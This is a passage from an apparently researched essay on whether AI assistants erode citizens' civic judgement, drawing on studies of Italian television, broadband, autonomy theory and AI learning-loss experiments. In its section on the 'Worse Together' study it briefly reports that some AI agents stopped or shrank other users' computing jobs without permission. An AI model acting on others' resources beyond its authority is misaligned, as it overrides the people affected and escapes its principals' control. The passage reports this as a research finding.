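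*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places rather than individual viewers, following a method that the economist Benjamin Olken had used in Indonesian villages. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers would not show what television did to them, because people who already find politics boring may watch more television. For example, of two towns 20 kilometres from the same transmitter, one with a clear line of sight might get Mediaset in 1983, while the other, behind a ridge, might not get it until 1988. Neither town chose its date, and the exact position of a ridge is unlikely to affect how people vote in any other way. If the towns differ years later, the extra years of television are the likely reason.

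The researchers made this comparison across about 7,500 municipalities. With engineering software, they calculated the signal that each one received in 1985, and the signal it would have received if nothing had stood in the way. They then estimated an equation of this form:

*vote share = β × actual signal + γ × unobstructed signal + local characteristics + error*

Places near a powerful transmitter tend to be near a city, so they differ from remote places in many ways. Including the unobstructed signal controls for those differences, so β, the effect of interest, reflects only differences in reception caused by hills and valleys. The local characteristics include altitude, ruggedness, income and education, and the researchers compared only places in the same small area.

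Several facts support a causal reading. Berlusconi had taken over most of the transmitters from local stations, so he had not chosen their sites with later elections in mind. After the adjustments, the 1985 signal was unrelated to how places had voted between 1976 and 1992. It was still related to income and education, so the researchers controlled for both. The estimates hardly changed when they kept only towns with 10,000 or fewer inhabitants, which no broadcaster would have made a special effort to reach.

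In the 2018 manuscript of the paper, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect lasted for five elections, up to 2008. It disappeared in 2013, but voters in the same places gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party hostile to Berlusconi. So gratitude to Berlusconi for the programmes is not a good explanation.

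Voting for Berlusconi is not a sign of incompetence. His party's manifestos were easier to read than its rivals', which a democrat might well see as a merit. The results for individuals are better evidence of civic capacities. The table shows the estimated effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger, by age in 1985. The skill scores come from a 2012 international test of adults, on which Italians averaged about 250 points. The other columns come from election surveys between 1994 and 2013 and show changes in percentage points.

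| Age in 1985 | Numeracy score | Literacy score | Interested in politics | Belongs to an association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | −16.8 | −12.6 | −14.7 | −10.5 |
| 10 to 24 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| 25 to 44 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +2.0 | −3.8 |
| 45 to 54 | no data | no data | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 55 and over | no data | no data | −3.3 | −6.5 |

Only the people who had been small children at the time show a clear loss. They scored lower, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth in literacy, and as adults they were less interested in politics and joined fewer groups. People over 55 were also more likely to vote for Berlusconi, but that is ordinary persuasion and not evidence of eroded capacities. They had got used to his channels, and when Mediaset introduced news programmes that favoured him, they watched those too.

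The size of the children's loss is much less certain than its direction. Only 4,598 Italians of all ages took the adult skills test, and the literacy result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Military records cover far more people, about 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978, who took psychological tests at around 18. Among them, a stronger signal lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was larger among the lowest scorers. The share of men who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The average loss was probably small and concentrated among people who were already struggling.

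Durante and colleagues also had no data on who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, and they matched people to the signal where they lived when they took part, which may not be where they grew up. Both problems would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The comparison would also tend to hide an effect, because everyone eventually got Mediaset. The researchers estimate that the early places had it for about seven years of the 1980s and the late ones for about four. But the survey results come from fairly small groups, which can make an effect look bigger than it is.

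People in early-signal places did not vote noticeably less in any of the six elections between 1994 and 2013, and in 2013 they voted slightly more. Someone judging the health of Italian democracy by turnout would therefore have missed the change.

### When television helped

Italy switched from analogue to digital television one area at a time between 2008 and 2012, which gave economists another chance to compare early and late areas. Once the authorities turned off the old signal, households needed a decoder to keep watching. In *More Channels, Lower Scores*, Caria, Checchi and colleagues (2026) report that cartoons and other children's entertainment grew from about 12 hours a day across all channels in 2007 to 179 in 2013. They compared the test scores of more than 8 million pupils and found that, two years after the switch, scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower in literacy and 0.12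 lower in maths.

The share of families with a decoder rose from 40% to 80%, so only some were new to digital television. Dividing the average loss by that 40-point increase gives a loss of 0.20 standard deviations in literacy and 0.30 in maths for children in the families that switched. This assumes that the switch harmed nobody who already had a decoder, which is doubtful, since many of the new channels reached those families too. The losses were largest among younger children and among pupils whose schools closed at midday, as one would expect if television took up time they would have spent learning. School results don't measure citizenship, but reading and arithmetic are among the skills a voter needs to judge a budget.

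Elsewhere, television did no harm or did some good. Caria and colleagues cite Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that the spread of television in the United States did not lower children's later test scores and may have raised them slightly. They also cite Kearney and Levine's finding that *Sesame Street*, an educational programme for young children, improved school performance, especially among disadvantaged children. In Britain, Nieto Castro found that the digital switchover raised the test scores of 11-year-olds, apparently because some stayed in to watch television instead of going out drinking. The effect of a new medium therefore depends on what it shows people and what they would otherwise have been doing.

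Television could even teach adults to read. Malisan (2025) studied *Non è mai troppo tardi* ("It's never too late"), a course for illiterate adults that Italian television broadcast from 1960 to 1968. The study compared Sicilian municipalities that the signal reached at different times, and found that going from no coverage to full coverage raised the literacy rate by one percentage point, or 18% of the total improvement in literacy over the period.

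### Broadband in Britain and Germany

The internet is closer to AI than television is, because people can use it to look things up, talk to each other and organise. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), Geraci, Nardotto, Reggiani and Sabatini studied how broadband affected civic life in Britain. The speed of a British connection long depended on the length of the wire to the local telephone exchange. Engineers had laid out that network in the 1930s for voice calls, where distance hardly mattered, so similar households could end up with very different internet speeds. Following the same people over time, the researchers found that faster access reduced civic engagement. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange cut involvement in political parties by about 19%, though few Britons are active in a party, so the absolute drop was small. Volunteering also fell, but people saw as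 much of their family and friends as before.

Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann had come to a different conclusion about Germany in *Surfing Alone?* (2014). In the 1990s, the state telephone company installed fibre-optic lines in parts of the former East Germany. Nobody could have foreseen that these lines would not work with the technology that later brought broadband to most German homes, and many households had to wait years for it. The researchers compared these households with nearby ones that had ordinary copper lines, and also followed individuals as they got broadband. They found no evidence that broadband reduced social contact or civic engagement, and some signs that it increased them, including in children's activities outside school.

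The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found that broadband kept people from their friends. The British study found less involvement in political parties and voluntary work, which depend on people turning up regularly for a cause, while the German study gave more weight to socialising and going out. The dates probably matter too. The German surveys ended in 2008, when people still used home broadband mostly for email and web pages, which make it easier to arrange an evening out. The British data run well into the 2010s, when people also used fast connections for streamed films and social media. The German study compared having broadband with not having it, while the British study largely compared faster and slower connections.

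The German result may also partly reflect limited data, because a study of a few thousand people can easily miss a modest decline. Nobody has measured the same activities in both countries over the same years, so we can't say how much each explanation contributes. The British result is more worrying for the argument about AI, because Tocqueville thought people learned to act together in associations, and having friends round may not teach the same thing.

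### What carries over to AI

The Italian case shows that a medium can weaken civic capacities without anyone intending it or forcing anyone to watch, and that offering people something better may not help much. Digital television brought Italian children an educational channel along with about a dozen entertainment channels. Average viewing of the two main entertainment channels that Caria and colleagues tracked rose from about 5 minutes a day to nearly 30, while viewing of the educational one stayed close to zero. Similarly, an AI assistant that can explain the council budget will do little for the civic capacities of a user who only asks it for entertainment.

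Italians who were already ten or older when Mediaset arrived showed no clear loss of skill. If AI works in the same way, researchers should look for harm first in children, and much of it may not affect elections until those children are adults. Their school results could change sooner, as children's results did within two years of the digital switchover. For adults, television took up time but didn't do their tasks for them. An Italian who wanted to complain to the council in 1985 still had to write the letter, which an AI assistant can now do. The Italian results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that delegating tasks to AI weakens adults' skills.

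An assistant may also save Ruth an hour on her complaint, which she could spend at a residents' meeting or watching television. Unlike television, a chatbot can answer questions, detect misunderstandings and challenge foolish claims. If one-way broadcasts could teach some Sicilians to read, a tutor that responds to each learner might do much better. Experiments with AI itself are needed to show whether people learn about politics from it.

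Those experiments can't rely on the kind of accident that made the Italian comparison possible. Chatbots reached most countries over internet connections that people already had, and ridges didn't delay their arrival in some towns for five years, as happened in Italy. Schools and employers adopt AI at different times, but they choose when, and early adopters probably differ from the rest in other ways. A school system that wanted to know how assistants affect its pupils could choose by lottery which schools get them first.

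## What it means for an AI to respect its user's autonomy

Several AI companies want their assistants to respect their users' autonomy, whereas nobody designed Italian entertainment television to respect its viewers' autonomy. How far this protects civic life depends on what the companies mean by respect. If it means preserving users' choices, Ruth's assistant could respect her autonomy for twenty years while her judgement faded. If it means protecting users' capacities, an assistant that weakened her judgement would have failed to respect her autonomy, and the obvious remedy would be a better assistant. Even a better assistant might leave her neighbours worse off.

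### An adviser that leaves every option open

Cass Sunstein, who once oversaw regulation at the White House, has made the best-known case for AI that guides people without taking away their options. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that such systems can help people avoid mistakes while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. He calls them choice engines, which he defined in *Brave New World?* (2024) as tools, usually online, that use some information about a person and their preferences to make one or more recommendations. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, and get a short list.

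A more ambitious engine would also correct its user's mistakes. Sunstein's main example is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate gains and losses. A buyer may reject a car that costs $800 more today but saves $8,000 over ten years. The engine could label that car the best choice for the buyer, who could still buy another. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price, but he also cites research in which buyers were very attentive to fuel costs. An engine designed as if everyone had this bias would sometimes correct people who had made no mistake.

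Sunstein prefers personal advice to general rules because the same measure can help one person and annoy another. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, who need more help. Some households would pay not to receive reports about their energy use. An engine could leave these people alone and help others. It could also vary in firmness. A mild one might list options, a firmer one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, and the firmest would block choices it classified as bad. Only blocking choices plainly fails the choice-preserving test, although requiring enough extra clicks could come close.

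The philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek gave liberal reasons to let people choose for themselves. Mill argued that ordinary people know far more about their own circumstances than any outsider can, and Hayek that useful knowledge is scattered among too many people for any central planner to collect. Both arguments get weaker if an AI knows someone's bank statements, medical history and past regrets better than that person does. Sunstein still insists on a high degree of freedom because people care about different things, and he thinks personalised advice can respect those differences.

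He also expects some engines to be bad, since they may be crude, share human biases or work for the seller. He therefore wants governments to update consumer protection law for AI and to check whether the way engines present choices is deceptive or manipulative. They might also restrict hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than another available option in every relevant way. These are sensible safeguards against engines that serve their users badly, but Ruth's assistant serves her well and would pass every check.

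### Mill's other argument

Brendan McCord thinks the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. His reply to Sunstein, *Brave New Nudge* (Cosmos Institute), relies on a second argument in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice. These powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who acts merely from custom gets no practice in working out what is best, or even in wanting it.

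McCord applies this to a woman who buys the car her engine recommends. She probably gets a better car than she would have found alone, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs or discovered what matters to her. This is trivial for one car. But after ten years of letting the engine settle her insurance, investments and career moves, she can still refuse its advice but may have little judgement left for deciding when to. McCord also thinks Sunstein uses only half of Hayek's argument. On McCord's account, people create local knowledge by trying things, living with the results and adjusting, so it isn't already there to be collected.

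Deferring to the engine could become self-reinforcing, because the more often it outperforms Ruth, the more sensible it is to defer and the less practice she gets. Her aims may also shift. A choice engine is supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, so something has to decide which of their wishes are biases. If Ruth would rather keep the library open than save £40 in council tax, that could be a considered value or mere nostalgia for the place where she did her homework. If the engine decides this for her, it partly chooses her aims, and she may feel only that she is becoming more rational. McCord compares the result to the mild, tutelary power that Tocqueville feared.

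Mill's sentence doesn't fully support McCord's argument, however. Even if people improve their powers only by using them, it doesn't follow that they lose those powers by using them less. Someone who gets back on a bicycle after ten years may quickly regain the skill, while someone who hasn't spoken French since school may have forgotten most of it. We can't tell from the comparison with muscles whether civic judgement is more like cycling or French. Mill's claim is most plausible for young people who have yet to develop their judgement. That fits the Italian television results, where only those who had been small children at the time showed a clear loss, and McCord's gravest warning is about a generation that grows up with choice engines.

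It also matters whether judgement is one ability or many. If it is one, Ruth exercises it all day at work and with her children, and handing over her ballot research may weaken it very little. If it is many, letting an AI choose her car won't affect how well she judges a councillor, and the only delegation that matters is civic, which is still rare. McCord's argument therefore applies to citizenship only if people delegate so widely that they get too little practice of any kind, or if they delegate civic judgement in particular. Either could happen, but the studies of students and programmers that he cites are about narrower skills and can't show that either will.

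*Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) points out that people often choose not to choose, because they are busy, afraid of getting it wrong, or bored by the subject. One partner in a marriage may handle the money, and people pay advisers to make decisions they could make themselves. By this argument, if Ruth leaves her insurance to an assistant so that she can think about her children's school, she is exercising her autonomy, and anyone who forces her to compare policies is overriding it. Sunstein thinks this holds even when the reason for wanting people to choose is Mill's, that choosing makes them independent and gives them initiative. He likes asking people whether they want to choose, although he admits that some would rather not answer that question either.

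This is a powerful objection to a law that makes Ruth do her own research. It is weaker against McCord, who proposes no such law and complains about what the engine does to its user. Sunstein (2014) grants part of that complaint in *Choosing Not to Choose*, accepting that the value of learning, and of forming one's own preferences, may count against letting others choose. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much of that learning people would lose and how much it is worth compared with better cars and pensions.

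Votes are different from cars, and Sunstein's argument allows for this. He observes that people are not allowed to formally hand their vote to someone else, and suggests that doing so might give up too much of their freedom or undo the logic of voting. He also says that requiring people to choose is not paternalistic if the purpose is to solve a collective action problem, where everyone ends up worse off because each person does what suits them best. Civic judgement fits this description fairly well. If Ruth can tell a good councillor from a bad one, her neighbours benefit too, so protecting her judgement for their sake would not be paternalism by Sunstein's definition, though it could still be a bad idea for other reasons.

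### What an assistant would have to protect

The capacity-protecting reading needs an account of which capacities count. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes autonomy as the effective capacity for self-government and divides it into two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means people's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and do not come from manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means they can act on those beliefs and values and have meaningful options. Prunkl lists losing the competence to make decisions as a threat to agency, on a par with losing basic freedoms. So if Ruth could no longer compare two candidates herself, her right to ignore the assistant's comparison would be worth less.

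McCord and Prunkl have the same worry but use "agency" differently. McCord uses it to mean the power to get what one wants, and contrasts it with autonomy, or self-rule. He would say that an assistant can increase Ruth's agency while reducing her autonomy. Prunkl would say that she has lost some agency, and therefore some autonomy.

Following the philosopher John Christman, Prunkl treats a choice as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. To apply this test, researchers would have to ask users about their choices as well as watch what they do. The test is good for detecting manipulation, since people who learn how a website tricked them are often angry about it, but poor for detecting fading judgement, because critical reflection itself requires judgement. A user who had forgotten how to compare candidates might look back over ten years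 of delegated ballots and approve of all of them. Researchers would also need to see how well that user could choose without the assistant.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) is more specific about competence. It looks at people who use AI to help with skilled decisions, and defines skilled competence as the ability to make informed judgements within a particular field. Part of that skill is knowing when to stop trusting a tool. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during a scan knows the image will be unreliable. An AI's wrong answer usually looks like a right one, so the user gets no signal to slow down and think.

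The second problem develops over years. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software did audit tasks less well than others with similar experience. They also cite research in which doctors who relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses. This can do harm even if the skill survives, because someone who can still spot a mistake but no longer trusts herself will accept the wrong answer. The auditors and doctors used their skills every working day. Ruth judges councillors every few years, so she may have less skill to lose, but she also has fewer chances to notice that she has lost it.

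Buijsman and colleagues worry about people losing control over their decisions and values more than about people losing particular skills. A programmer who gets worse at writing code alone, but writes better code with an AI, may have made a good trade. The capacity-protecting reading therefore allows Ruth's assistant to do the arithmetic on her council tax bill, provided she can still decide whether the councillors who set it deserve another term. The remedies Buijsman and colleagues suggest include clearer roles for people and machines, warnings about likely errors, training that keeps skills up, and well-placed obstacles that make users pause.

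Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people need AI advice but shouldn't let it steer them. Modern life may offer them more decisions than they can cope with alone, but taking AI advice risks what he calls "autocomplete for life". He objects to steering largely because of its effects on society. Science and markets correct their mistakes because many people try different things and learn from what happens. If a few AI systems guide everybody with the same built-in picture of the world, fewer people will try the alternatives. His example is employer pensions that required almost no planning by workers. They served people well until governments and employers changed the rules, and by then workers had probably become less able to plan for themselves.

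Personalised steering also creates a political problem. If Koralus sees a warning about sugary drinks and his neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about or defend. The same would be true if Ruth's assistant mostly told her about buses and her neighbour's mostly told him about policing. Each could get an accurate account of the same candidate without knowing what the other had heard.

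Koralus proposes AI agents that, like Socrates, ask questions to help people examine their views. If Ruth asked about the bus route, such an agent might ask what she would cut to pay for it, and whether she would still want it if hardly anyone used it. This would give her more practice in judgement than a ready-made comparison does, but she might not tolerate the questions for long at seven in the morning. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that confronts them with warnings they dislike, and his own agents face a similar problem. The questions can also steer Ruth, since whoever picks them decides which of her views are examined closely. Whether a liberal state could promote such agents anyway is a separate question.

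### What AI companies ask of their models

Leading AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these draw on both readings of autonomy. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic wants the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to encourage independent thinking. It accepts users' reliance on Claude where they would endorse it on reflection. For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but a student may. Anthropic also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

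The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on intellectual freedom. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, not to flatter users, and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence. It also says it will not allow people to use its models as tools for undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. That comes close to the harm at issue here, but a rule against using AI as a tool for erosion most naturally covers people who intend the harm, and Ruth and her neighbours are only trying to save time.

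Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at its task, according to a report that month in *THE Journal*, an education technology magazine. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft wants to limit the model's autonomy here, not the user's. Ruth could have complete control of her assistant in this sense and still be unable to judge what it told her.

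Anthropic's standard is the closest of the three to the capacity-protecting reading but, like Christman's test, it relies on reflection that long dependence might have weakened. It is also hard to apply in a single conversation, because a model that helps Ruth with a ballot may have no record of whether this is her first request or her tenth, and one delegated ballot does her no harm. All these documents state what the companies intend, and separate testing is needed to show whether their models follow them.

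### How respect for each user can fail them all

The idea of collective self-defeat comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit examined theories that tell people to give special weight to their own interests, or to those of their own children. Such theories can defeat themselves because they give different people different aims. Assistants that each serve their own user are in a similar position, since each has a different person to please.

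Suppose that 1,000 people use AI assistants. Each gains 10 units of benefit by delegating civic tasks, but costs each of the other 999 people 0.02 units, perhaps because there is one person fewer to argue with or one more letter in the council's queue. If *k* of the others delegate, a user ends up with

*10 − 0.02k* by delegating, or *−0.02k* by not delegating.

Delegating leaves a user 10 units better off whatever the others do, so an assistant that serves only its user's interests will recommend it every time. But if everyone delegates, *k* is 999 and each user ends up with 10 − 19.98 = −9.98, which is 9.98 units worse than if nobody had delegated.

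The group loses from the start, because the first person to delegate gains 10 units and the others lose 19.98 between them. The people who delegate won't notice this for a long time. When 300 people have delegated, each of them is still 4.02 units ahead, while each of the other 700 is 6 units behind. The delegators fall behind only when there are more than 501 of them. Until then, they could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made their lives better, and the others would have a good reason to join them.

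The users would be better off overall if each act of delegation harmed every other person by less than about 0.01 units, but nobody has measured the real figure. The calculation also assumes that every act of delegation does the same amount of harm. In practice, a town may lose very little when the first neighbour stops talking about politics, and a good deal more when the five-hundredth does.

Neither reading of autonomy rules out this result. Every user can refuse the advice, so the assistants satisfy the choice-preserving reading. They may also satisfy the capacity-protecting reading, because the losses can occur without damaging the user's own judgement. Ruth could stay an excellent judge of councillors and still deprive her neighbours of a good argument. Her assistant could explain this to her, but if she alone stopped delegating, she would give up 10 units and still suffer the losses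 caused by the others' delegating. The assistants or their users would need some way to act together to prevent those losses.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

Researchers have begun to test what happens when many AI agents, each with its own user, have to share something. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated 77 scenarios in which users' requests could not all be met in full. In some, researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers tried to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, or friends arranged a group meal or trip. In one version of each scenario, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In a third, the agents could not message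 each other directly.

The table compares the first two arrangements for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Figures for computing and software are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they show how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
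|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

For the group meals and trips, the researchers checked whether the final order or booking respected one request, such as to order only a side dish. The single agent respected it about twice as often. Messages made a big difference with the computing budget, where agents that couldn't send them achieved just 7% and 2% of the best result. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without messages usually did at least as well as teams with them.

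Many of these agents did not serve even their own users well, so much of what looks like Parfit's problem here was a more ordinary failure. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the important message to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. Users of such assistants would have good reason to complain about their own assistants as well as everyone else's.

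The remedies are more encouraging for liberals than the comparison itself. A single agent that set priorities for a whole town would be much like Tocqueville's tutelary power, but separate agents often did as well as a single agent once they had common rules or a leader. Clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent. In the software scenarios, teams reached 97% with a lead agent and an agreed order of priority, and Opus 5's agents did about as well with the agreed order alone. The researchers also reran the Claude teams' failed group orders with a check that made agents read their messages before ordering. The important request then survived in 73% of Opus 5's reruns and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without the check.

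Somebody had to write those rules and make every agent follow them, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces may have neither a leader nor extra guidance. The researchers also decided how much each computing job was worth, so the agents' choices could be right or wrong. A town has no agreed way to value a bus route against library hours, and much of its politics consists of arguing about such trade-offs. The experiment also had no human users, so it can't show how having an agent affects a person's own abilities.

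In the computing scenarios, respecting individual users sometimes conflicted with getting good results for the group. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

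## Whether relying on AI weakens civic competence

Several research teams have tested how people perform, mostly on schoolwork, after losing access to an AI assistant they had been using. Others have tested whether chatbots teach voters about politics. The results appear to conflict. Students who practise with AI often do worse without it, but voters who ask a chatbot about an issue end up at least as well informed as those who look it up themselves.

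### How a skill could fade

Suppose Ruth used to spend two hours before each election reading leaflets and the council's voting records. Her AI assistant now compares the candidates in a minute. The reading was a chore, but it also gave her practice in judging whether a candidate's record was as good as the leaflet claimed. With less practice, she would need three hours to do the same reading by the next election, and she would trust her own conclusion less. She would then have more reason to delegate than she had the first time.

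A toy model with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Let *S* be Ruth's skill, from 0 to 100, and *u* the share of her civic tasks that she still does unaided:

*next year's S = 0.9 × this year's S + 10 × u*

She loses a tenth of her skill each year, and practice restores up to 10 points. If she does everything herself, she loses 10 points and regains 10, so her skill stays at 100. If she delegates half, she regains only 5. Her skill drops to 95 after the first year and about 80 after five, and eventually settles at 50, where she loses and regains 5 points a year.

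In that version she always delegates half. If she instead delegates more as her skill declines, so that *u* is half of *S*/100, her skill falls by 5% every year and never levels off. After five years it is 77, close to the 80 in the first version, but after twenty years it is 36 rather than 56. Even a five-year study might not distinguish a loss that levels off from one that continues because lower skill leads to more delegation, and most experiments so far have lasted between 15 minutes and a few weeks.

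The model leaves out relearning and any practice Ruth gets at work, and it also counts every task as equally good practice. The fifth leaflet probably teaches her less than the first, so halving her practice might reduce her skill by much less than half.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the start of this process on 1,222 American adults. In three experiments, they gave randomly chosen participants OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others worked without AI. After several problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do unaided. Two experiments used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants could skip any problem and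 there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so people who skipped had mostly decided not to try.

The table shows how they did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

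The first experiment probably exaggerates the damage. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants solve enough to stay in. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before participants had access to the AI. The gap in solving problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping them became small enough to be due to chance.

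How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they mostly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference could reflect motivation, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

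People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap. Practice could explain part of it, because the people without AI had just worked through increasingly hard problems and many of those with AI had not. Liu and colleagues also suggest that once people have had answers within seconds, a minute's work starts to feel like a lot, which makes them more tempted to ask the AI again. This is the feedback in the toy model, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

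Persistence may matter more to citizens than skill with fractions. The participants were paid the same whether or not they tried. Citizens are in much the same position, because one vote almost never decides an election and nobody pays residents to read a planning report.

An earlier trial gives firmer evidence about hints, because the researchers decided which students got them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised maths with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second with a chatbot that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. Both chatbots used GPT-4.

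*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* found that an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% and a tutoring version that gave hints raised them by 127%, according to a summary on a Stanford website. Once the students lost access, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who never had AI. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, but its users' large practice gains did not last. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would therefore have overestimated how much both chatbots helped students learn.

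Some of the loss can last for weeks. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic in AI with or without ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*. The test measured what students remembered. Citizens can look up most facts about the council again, so forgetting them matters less than losing the ability to judge them.

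### Two and a half years in Chinese schools

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed a much larger group of students, who picked their own AI tools. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. By June 2025, about 80% of them used AI, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. These users started at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their marks after they took up AI with changes over the same months among students who never did.

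After six months of AI use, students' homework marks were 18% higher and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses in the big entrance exams built up more slowly, reaching 24% in the exam for senior high school and 18% in the one for university among students who had used AI for at least two years. If the entrance exam findings are right, short trials miss much of the harm, but this evidence is weaker because it includes only one or two results per student.

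The average loss was largest in the social sciences, at 27%, with especially large losses in politics and geography. It was about 22% in maths and science, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. The politics result is the closest the research on learning comes to measuring civic competence, but it is not a very good measure, because politics is an exam subject in China's national curriculum. A student with a lower mark has learned less of the course but may be no worse at judging an official.

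The losses are suspiciously large. A fall of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the range to below nine in ten of the others. The figure is this high partly because marks averaged over many subjects vary less than marks in one, but the loss in maths alone was still 0.84 standard deviations. Doing homework faster cut students' total study time by only 5% to 6%, which seems too little to explain such losses. Strömberg and colleagues think students probably also handed other schoolwork to AI, and learned less in class because they had practised less.

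Another possibility is that students who were losing interest in school took up AI and stopped studying at about the same time. Strömberg and colleagues have a good reply. Marks of students who took up AI moved together with those of students who didn't until the first group started using it, and only five students without AI saw their marks fall as much within six months. A problem that is harder to answer is that the students themselves reported, in June 2025, the dates they first used AI. Teachers told them to check the date on their accounts, but nobody knows how many did.

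Students who used AI without saving time on homework lost very little in exam performance. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were finishing their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. The rest took about as long as students without AI and did about as well in exams, but their higher homework marks suggest that they were still using it. The average exam loss was also larger with heavier use, at 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

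Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can even help people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In half the sessions, students were allowed to use AI and given a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent as long on the task as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

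These two studies suggest that AI does harm when people use it to avoid practice. In China, most users saved time and learned less. In the American experiment, AI saved no time overall, perhaps because students had a fixed session, few distractions and a payment that depended on their performance. Ruth has none of these and uses her assistant to save time, so unless she spends that time on politics, she is more like the Chinese students who finished early.

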